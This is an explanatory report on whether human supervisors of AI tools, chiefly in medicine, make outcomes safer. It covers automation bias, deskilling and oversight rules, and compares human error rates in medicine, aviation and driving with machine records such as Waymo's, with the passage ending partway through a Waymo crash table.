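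## The case for keeping a person in charge, and how well people supervise machines

A doctor looking at a scan sometimes notices a tumour that software has missed, and engineers cannot yet build a simple device to catch such misses. People who want to keep a person in charge think regulators should judge the person and the machine together, with the machine advising and the person making the final decision.

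Supporters of keeping a person in charge mainly argue that people and machines fail differently, as van Winkel and colleagues' small mammography study suggested, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A person may also notice a danger that no engineer specified, and can answer to the patient for the decision. Neither the person nor the machine has to be safe enough alone if the two are safe enough together.

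This only works if the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

### How much a supervisor helps

Suppose software makes 40 dangerous errors in 1,000 cases and a supervising doctor catches half of them, leaving 20. She will also sometimes overrule the software when it is right. If she does that in 1% of the 960 correct cases, she adds about 10 errors, for a total of about 30. At 2%, she adds about 19, for a total of about 39, almost as many as the software makes without her.

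More generally, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the supervisor catches and *w* the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrules. The error rate of the two together is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Supervision reduces errors only if *w*, the share of correct outputs the supervisor wrongly overrules, is below *ce*/(1 − *e*), where *c* is the share of errors the supervisor catches and *e* is the software's error rate. For a supervisor who catches half the errors, that limit is 2.1% when the software errs in 4% of cases, but only 0.5% when it errs in 1%. The table shows the results for three programs if this supervisor wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs.

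| Software's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 116 |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

She reduces the poor program's errors by 42%, but makes the excellent program two and a half times as dangerous.

A hospital may not know whether it has bought a program that makes 200 errors or one that makes 10. If the two are equally likely, it should expect 105 errors without the supervisor and about 70 with her. Supervision can therefore be good insurance while there is little evidence about a machine, even if it would do harm once the machine had proved excellent.

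The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary further test. A clinic could let the doctor order more tests but not cancel the software's warnings, so that she could not overrule a correct one.

### Experiments with people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

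The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. Two tasks, which researchers tested with the same experimental design, show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
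|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird result is what supporters of human control hope for, but the hotel result suggests their case weakens as machines overtake people at a task. However, the participants ranged from doctors to online workers, and the experiments may not reflect how people use AI in real jobs.

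The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

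Trials with doctors give similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' scores in two later trials, one of them published in 2026, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either. Written cases may favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts matter.

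Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each doctor answered alone, then saw an answer with supporting citations from software built on a language model and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

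Yet the doctors would have done better by copying the software every time. Judging by the study's figures, the software was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The questions came from public tests that may have been in its training data, so it might do less well with new patients.

### Automation bias

Supervisors miss many of a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

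| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and every group rejected nearly a fifth or more of the correct ones. At those rates, the most experienced would rate about 37 of the 50 mammograms correctly and the least experienced about 33, compared with 38 for the suggestions alone.

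A real product that was wrong this often would probably lose radiologists' trust. But they might check a more reliable product even less.

Experience gave more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine people reading brain scans. Inexperienced readers judged scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 when software wrongly flagged an aneurysm on those scans. Very experienced readers judged them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

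Following a machine's advice can do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the software's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an older review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot else to think about.

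Citations and explanations give the supervisor something to check, but they don't reliably solve the problem. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. When a doctor was right and the software was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the software, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. The difference is large, though it rests on only 48 cases. *AI Consilium* describes another experiment in which biased AI advice reduced doctors' accuracy and visual explanations did not prevent the drop.

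Doctors may rely on AI less in practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before the consultation. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that they were not just copying the assessment. But the similarity of the notes doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a dangerous mistake in it.

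### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is so hard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking on work that human operators had done. Designers often saw the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. This left the operator with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something went wrong.

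Operators lose the skills they need to take over from an automatic system if they rarely use them. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner tends to overshoot and then overcorrect. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. When the automatic system fails, the plant is probably behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

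The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do that.

People also struggle to watch for rare faults. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Requiring operators to write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

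If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to check whether each decision is right makes little sense. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A doctor supervising software that detects cancer better than she does is in a similar position, though she can still look for obvious mistakes, such as a scan from the wrong patient.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

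The first operators of automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have those skills to fall back on, and the same concern now applies to doctors.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, the clinics began using AI software on some days to mark possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the change to 22.4% in the three months after.

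After the clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI and 22.4% on days without it. Before the clinics had AI, the rate was 28.4%, though the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if using it made doctors worse on the days without it.

The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed between the two periods, and the rate of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not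 fall. Budzyń and colleagues report that detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the trial could have missed a modest effect.

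The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less carefully on days without AI if they have it on other days, and recover after it is withdrawn completely. Training with AI might even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later examinations by doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six doctors.

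Even a temporary decline would matter if doctors are meant to be the failsafe, because a doctor who usually works with AI may have to work without it when it breaks down. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that practising one task less and concentrating on others is not necessarily harmful. This shift becomes unsafe if a hospital does not preserve the skills its doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

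### Rules that require a supervisor

Many laws allow officials or companies to use AI on the condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the researcher Ben Green argues that if the supervisor cannot spot the algorithm's mistakes, such a rule reduces scrutiny of a flawed system without fixing it. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

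A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. Suppose an agency normally allows software to make at most 40 errors in 1,000 cases, but accepts a program that makes 60 because an official will check its decisions. If the official catches only a fifth of the errors, 48 remain, which is more than the agency would have allowed with no supervisor. If the agency had kept its limit of 40, the same official would have reduced the errors to 32 or fewer. A weak supervisor can therefore still be useful, as long as nobody relaxes other requirements because of her.

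Like safety drivers, doctors and officials who supervise AI can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In the commentary *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI, gives the example of social workers who use software to assess risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

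Fear of blame could also make automation bias worse. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, AI professor Allan Tucker suggests that a doctor may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it.

Htin would therefore make a hospital liable for negligence if it assigned someone to supervise AI without designing the job around what people can do. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. These proposals would put more responsibility on the organisations that can redesign the system or the job, but a doctor who approves results without looking at them should still be held accountable.

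### When a person can work as a failsafe

Bainbridge thought a person could take over a process if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She concluded that the plant should not be built if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Between these extremes, people can sometimes gain time by using responses they have practised thoroughly. A radiologist can usually take a few more minutes over a scan, but a safety driver may have only a second or two to prevent a crash.

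A person supervising a machine needs evidence that does not come from the machine. A radiologist can look at the scan herself, whereas the operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had to rely on the machine's own screen. Htin points out that a doctor cannot properly check software that relies on patterns no human can see.

Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover, so Bainbridge wanted machines to make their failures obvious. Designers of learned systems can partly follow her advice by having the software warn the supervisor when a case is unlike those in its training data, although it may miss some of these cases.

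Htin also suggests that supervisors record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. This at least makes them think about the case, but it does not eliminate automation bias. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their answers first, and many still abandoned a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

Bainbridge recommended that operators of an automated plant control it by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, operators should practise solving problems as well as following procedures. The most reliable machines may need the most operator training, because their operators see the fewest failures at work. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly spend periods working or doing simulations without AI.

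Another option is to divide the work, with people handling the cases they do better and the machine handling the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In their 2026 analysis, they found better results when people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Dividing the work also requires knowing in advance which cases the machine is likely to get wrong.

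Hospitals can measure how well people supervise machines. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Hospitals should also count how often supervisors catch the machine's errors and how often they wrongly overrule it, for instance by testing them on old cases with known outcomes. They should do this in training, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone deliberately made it fail more often during real work. If supervisors cause more harm than they prevent, the hospital should change how they work with the machine or, if that fails, let the machine decide alone.

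## How often people err in medicine, flying and driving

A hospital cannot tell whether software is safer than its doctors without knowing how often the doctors are wrong. Yet published estimates of annual deaths from medical errors in American hospitals range from about 22,000 to more than 250,000. The figures for pilots and drivers are more reliable, but people often misinterpret them.

### Deaths from medical error

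The best-known estimate of deaths from medical error in US hospitals is 44,000 to 98,000 a year, from *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine. The higher figure came from a review of hospital records in New York. *Medical errors* reports that the reviewers examined 31,429 records and found that 3.7% of patients had suffered an adverse event, meaning an injury from their medical care. They considered 69% of these events preventable. The Institute calculated how often such events had killed patients and applied that rate to all US hospital admissions. A similar study in Utah and Colorado gave the lower figure.

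In 2016, Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University raised the estimate to about 251,000 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They averaged the death rates from four earlier studies and multiplied the result by 35 million admissions. Three of those studies had found a combined total of only 35 deaths, so judging a few cases differently could have changed the national figure by tens of thousands.

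*Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin et al., 2020) gives a much lower estimate. It combines eight studies in which doctors reviewed a total of 12,503 hospital deaths. The doctors judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable, which corresponds to about 22,000 a year in the United States. About 7,000 of those would be patients who could otherwise have expected to live more than three months.

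Rodwin and colleagues' calculation implies about 715,000 hospital deaths a year. The table compares each estimate with that total.

| Estimate | Deaths from error per year | Share of 715,000 hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 1999 | 44,000–98,000 | 6–14% |
| Makary and Daniel, 2016 | 251,000 | 35% |
| Rodwin and colleagues, 2020 | 22,000 | 3% |

Much of the gap comes from which patients the reviewers started with. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Preventable hospital death estimates are too high, study finds*, reviewers in most earlier studies looked for patients who had suffered an adverse event, then checked whether it was preventable and whether the patient died. In the studies that Rodwin and colleagues combined, reviewers started with patients who had died and judged whether each death was preventable.

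Suppose a man with advanced cancer receives the wrong antibiotic and dies two days later. A reviewer who starts by examining the antibiotic may record a preventable error followed by a death, while one who starts by examining the death may conclude that the man would have died that week anyway.

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer showed in 2001 how much estimates of preventable deaths depend on the question reviewers are asked. They had doctors review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. The doctors rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But they estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good mental health with the best possible care.

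Rodwin and colleagues therefore give the best estimate of how many hospital deaths better care would have prevented, but it has weaknesses too. The studies behind it took place in Canada and Europe, and Rodwin called for more direct American research, according to Medical Xpress' *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows* (2020). Reviewers also cannot spot errors that left no trace in the records. The estimate excludes patients who died after going home or survived with a disability.

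The definition of a preventable death can leave out some of the harm. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, counted a death in an English hospital as avoidable only if reviewers thought there was at least a 50% chance that it could have been avoided. If 100 patients who died had each had a 40% chance of surviving with better care, none of their deaths would be avoidable under that definition, although better care would have saved about 40 of them.

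### Missed diagnoses

Many diagnostic errors happen outside hospitals, in clinics and doctors' offices. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues estimated that missed or delayed diagnoses kill about 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disable 424,000 (*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, 2023). The combined total is 795,000, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million.

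Newman-Toker and colleagues calculated the harm disease by disease. For stroke, they started with 952,000 cases a year. Earlier research suggested that doctors initially miss 17.5% of strokes, or about 166,000, and that 9.8% of all stroke patients, or about 94,000, die or suffer permanent disability after a missed diagnosis. The researchers repeated this calculation for 14 other diseases, then scaled up the results to cover all dangerous diseases.

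Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, agree that the problem is large but question several steps in the calculations. All the calculations use the same average rate of serious harm per diagnostic error, based on 374 cases of harm among 1,216 errors in five studies. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the worst ones. The data also don't show what would have happened to the same patients with a prompt diagnosis, so Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues prefer to say that errors contributed to the harm. They consider a lower estimate of 549,000 more realistic because it counts only each patient's main diagnosis.

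The 371,000 deaths are not directly comparable with Rodwin and colleagues' 22,000, because the 371,000 include deaths outside hospital and some patients who might have died even with the right diagnosis.

The error rates for individual diseases are more useful for judging a machine than the national total. Doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses, according to Newman-Toker and colleagues. The average across the dangerous diseases they studied was 11%. A program that missed 10% of cases of each disease would therefore miss far fewer spinal abscesses than doctors do, but more than six times as many heart attacks. Most people who visit a doctor do not have a dangerous disease, so fewer than one visit in 1,000 leads to serious harm from a missed diagnosis.

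### Recent reviews of hospital records

Reviewers of patients' records still find many errors. In 2024, Andrew Auerbach and colleagues published a study of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care at 29 American hospitals. Reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of them, and judged that diagnostic errors had contributed to about 6.6% of the deaths. These patients were unusually sick, so the 23% figure does not apply to hospital patients in general.

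*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports that reviewers found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 medical inpatients, or 15%. Forty-three of the 52 came to some harm, including five who suffered major harm.

Reviewers find more harm when they include drugs, surgery and infections. In a random sample of 2,809 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, 24% involved at least one adverse event, according to the Lown Institute's *Despite patient safety efforts, adverse events in hospitals still common, study shows*. About 7% involved a preventable event, and 1% involved a preventable event that was serious, life-threatening or fatal.

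Federal reviewers also examined a sample of patients on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, who were in hospital in October 2018. Public Citizen's *Patient Harm Remains Pervasive in Hospitalized Medicare Patients* reports their estimate that adverse events contributed to the deaths of 14,800 patients that month. The sample contained only 11 adverse events that contributed to a death, seven of them preventable. A simple extrapolation from those seven gives about 113,000 preventable deaths a year, but with so few cases, chance alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 45,000 to 230,000.

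### Errors in the cockpit

Airlines can observe errors as they happen instead of reconstructing them from notes, as hospital reviewers have to. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on an ordinary flight and records each error and how the crew responds. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect, who helped develop the method at the University of Texas, summarised the results from thousands of flights in 2006. Observers saw at least one error on about 80% of flights, and about three per flight on average. Most were minor, such as skipping a checklist item or setting a wrong altitude and then correcting it. About a quarter of the errors led to another error or put the aircraft in a state it should not have been in, such as flying too fast on the approach.

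Crews failed to notice or respond to roughly half of their errors in these audits, although people often cite the audits as proof that pilots catch nearly all of them. Most of the errors they missed or left alone were harmless because the aircraft had height, speed and time to spare, or because a later check removed the problem. Pilots may also be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching, so the real error rate could be higher.

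Fatal accidents are very rare by comparison. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. There was one in 2023, so a single year's count is weak evidence of a trend. If crews still make about three errors per flight, they made about 17 million for every fatal accident in 2024.

Crew error nevertheless plays a part in most airline accidents, as EASA acknowledges. For three reasons, this does not show that flying would be safer without pilots, though people often turn it into the claim that pilot error causes most accidents and draw that conclusion.

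Poor design can cause human error. During the Second World War, American bomber pilots repeatedly raised the wheels instead of the wing flaps after landing, so the aircraft dropped onto its belly. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat next to each other and felt the same. He proposed putting a small wheel on one and a wedge on the other so pilots could tell them apart by touch. Blaming only the pilots would have meant missing the easiest way to prevent more of these accidents.

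Pilot error can account for a growing share of accidents even when pilots are causing fewer of them. Suppose an airline industry has 50 accidents from mechanical faults and 50 from pilot error. Better engines then cut the mechanical accidents to 5, and better training cuts the pilot-error accidents to 20. Pilot error now accounts for 80% of accidents, up from 50%, although it causes 60% fewer accidents than before.

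**Accident statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.** Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA estimated in 2019 that pilots deal with a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident involving human error. They assumed a malfunction occurs on about 20% of flights and human error plays a part in about 80% of accidents. Most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash, so the figure greatly overstates how often pilots save an aircraft. But an aircraft without pilots would still have to handle the malfunctions that could cause a crash.

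### Do drivers cause 94% of crashes?

The most common statistic in arguments for self-driving cars is that human error causes 94% of crashes. It comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007, its investigators examined 5,470 crashes at the scene. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events before it.

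Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. They could not determine it in the remaining 2%. NHTSA warns that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding that the driver was at fault.

Suppose a driver with worn tyres approaches a junction on a wet road, sees the stop sign late because a tree hides it, and slides into another car. An investigator might record the driver's late reaction as the critical reason. New tyres or a pruned tree could also have prevented the crash, but the 94% statistic would not show that.

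The survey probably also missed some mechanical faults, because investigators only looked at the outside of the vehicles and so mostly found problems with visible parts such as tyres. One resident cited the survey's 2% figure for vehicles in testimony to the Maine legislature as a reason to doubt that safety inspections make roads safer, but the investigators did not inspect the cars in enough detail to support that conclusion.

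Officials have often ignored the regulator's warning. Stanford CIS (2013) traced an earlier version of the claim, which put the figure at 93%, to a 2008 report on the same survey. That report gave totals but did not state the percentage. Streetsblog USA (2020) criticised officials up to the US transport secretary for repeating the 94% claim. Visual Expert points out that NHTSA's own website once stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates major accidents, later called for the government to stop using the figure, in a dispute reported by Vice.

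The 94% figure also does not show how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. Of the crashes in which investigators assigned the reason to a driver, 41% involved a failure to notice something and 33% a bad decision, such as driving too fast or misjudging a gap. Sleep or a similar lapse accounted for 7%. Software does not fall asleep, but like a driver it can fail to notice a cyclist or misjudge a gap.

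In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, reanalysed more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey. They estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of these crashes if they eliminated errors of perception and incapacity, such as falling asleep, but otherwise drove like people. To prevent most of the rest, the cars would also have to be designed to prioritise safety over speed and convenience.

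### Deaths per mile

The number of road deaths is much less open to dispute than their causes. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. That is one death per 91 million miles, a distance that would take a person driving 13,000 miles a year 7,000 years to cover. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The rate tends to be lower early in the year, so the full-year figure may be higher.

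The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate of 1.12 for the same six months. The Council, a non-profit, includes deaths up to a year after a crash and those in places such as driveways and car parks. NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

Both figures are averages over very different kinds of driving. For the first three months of 2026, NHTSA estimates 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi. A self-driving car with a rate of 1.0 would be safer than human drivers in Mississippi but about twice as dangerous as those in Massachusetts. The national rate also changes over time. It rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, so the same self-driving car could have looked safer than people in 2021 but not in 2019.

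### How engineers estimate human error

The nuclear industry developed methods to estimate how often an operator will make a particular error, such as pressing the wrong switch, which death rates do not measure. It needed them because a safety analysis of a power station has to include its staff. The best known is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a probability of error for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for the chance that someone will catch the mistake.

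Suppose an operator has to switch off a pump. The instruction is one step in a long written procedure, and he ticks off each step as he goes. The switch is one of several that look alike and differ only in their labels. He is skilled but very busy, and a colleague checks his work against a written list. The handbook's figures give this result:

| Part of the calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| He skips the step | 0.003 |
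| He uses the wrong switch | 0.003 |
| He makes either error | 0.006 |
| He makes either error under a heavy workload, which doubles the risk | 0.012 |
| His colleague also misses the error, which happens one time in 10 | 0.0012 |

The pump stays on about once in 830 attempts, but the last row assumes that the colleague checks independently. If the colleague tends to trust the operator, THERP's formula for "high dependence" raises the chance of missing the error from *N* to (1 + *N*)/2. With *N* = 0.1, the colleague misses 55% of the errors instead of 10%, and the pump stays on about once in 150 attempts. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, the nurses who shared their answers before a double check would have weakened it in the same way.

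The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst chooses one of a few general types of task. Their error probabilities range from 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task that someone does at speed to 0.00002 for responding to a system that has its own automatic supervision. The analyst then multiplies the figure for each condition that makes errors more likely:

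error probability = basic probability × [1 + (maximum effect − 1) × share that applies]

Switching off the pump counts as changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking, a type of task with a basic error probability of 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply this probability by up to 11. An analyst who thinks 20% of this effect applies gets a multiplier of 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.2 = 3 and a probability of 0.009. Another analyst who chooses 50% gets a multiplier of 6 and a probability of 0.018.

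For the same task, the two methods give estimates from 0.0012 to 0.018, a fifteenfold range. Much of their data came from expert judgment or from work unlike the task being assessed. When researchers compared the predictions of several methods with the performance of real crews in a Norwegian nuclear simulator, teams of analysts often gave very different probabilities for the same event. The methods are more useful for finding weak points in a task, such as identical switches or a checker who does not really check, than for proving that a person meets an outcome threshold.

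### Are people very reliable?

By these methods, a trained operator makes a mistake between once in 50 and once in 1,000 attempts at an ordinary task. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the online forum LessWrong, estimates a far lower rate for drivers, at one fatal mistake per 10 billion decisions. That estimate is based on about one death per 100 million miles on American roads and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. One of the best AI results the essay cites is a text-generating model that failed about once in 33,000 attempts.

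The essay uses this gap to explain why driverless cars were taking so long to arrive. AI researchers usually measured average performance, and a score of 99.9% is excellent on a test of reading handwritten digits. But a driver with the same score would make a serious mistake once in every 1,000 decisions and, with no chance to correct it, would soon crash.

That is a good reason to distrust impressive test scores, but the figure of one in 10 billion depends almost entirely on the assumption of 100 decisions per mile. The table uses the 2025 death rate to show how the figure changes under other assumptions.

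| Assumed number of decisions | Decisions per death |
|---|---|
| 1,000 per mile | 91 billion |
| 100 per mile | 9.1 billion |
| 1 per mile | 91 million |
| 1 every 1,000 miles | 91,000 |

The last row may be realistic. One commenter on the essay objects that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with another one. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane, for example, usually steers back. If a situation where one wrong decision would kill someone arises only once in 1,000 miles, drivers make the wrong decision in about one in 91,000 of those situations. That makes them less than three times as reliable as the text-generating model, although writing a sentence and avoiding a crash are very different tasks.

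Counting decisions also makes it hard to compare people with machines. At 30 miles an hour, a driver who makes 100 decisions per mile makes one every 1.2 seconds. Software that reconsiders its route 10 times a second would make 1,200 decisions over the same mile. If it killed people at the same rate per mile as human drivers, it would seem 12 times as reliable per decision.

The essay makes a similar calculation for airline pilots. If each flight gives them 100 chances to crash the aircraft, they crash it about once in a billion chances. Observers in cockpits see about three errors per flight, or about three in every 100 chances. The two rates differ so much because almost none of the errors ends in a crash.

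Several commenters make this point about human reliability in general. Engineers have spent decades designing roads, cars and operating theatres so that human mistakes do less harm, and people slow down when they see something they don't understand. One commenter also asks why deliberate harm should not count, since a pilot who crashes on purpose also kills the passengers. The essay's author replies that intentional killing is a different problem from error, and that pilot suicides are extremely rare.

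Counting deaths and injuries per mile avoids most of these problems. It accounts for errors that drivers correct, those that other drivers compensate for and those that kill, without anyone having to guess how many decisions a driver makes.

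## How machines compare with people on the same work

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, so Waymo's record provides the most direct comparison between a machine and people doing the same work. Researchers have run more randomised trials in medicine, but most test a doctor who uses a machine, and very few measure deaths or injuries.

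### Waymo's record

Waymo counts its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, and compares them with the number it would expect if local human drivers had driven the same distance. The table gives its September 2026 figures. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages the company publishes.

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo's cars | Difference |
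|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

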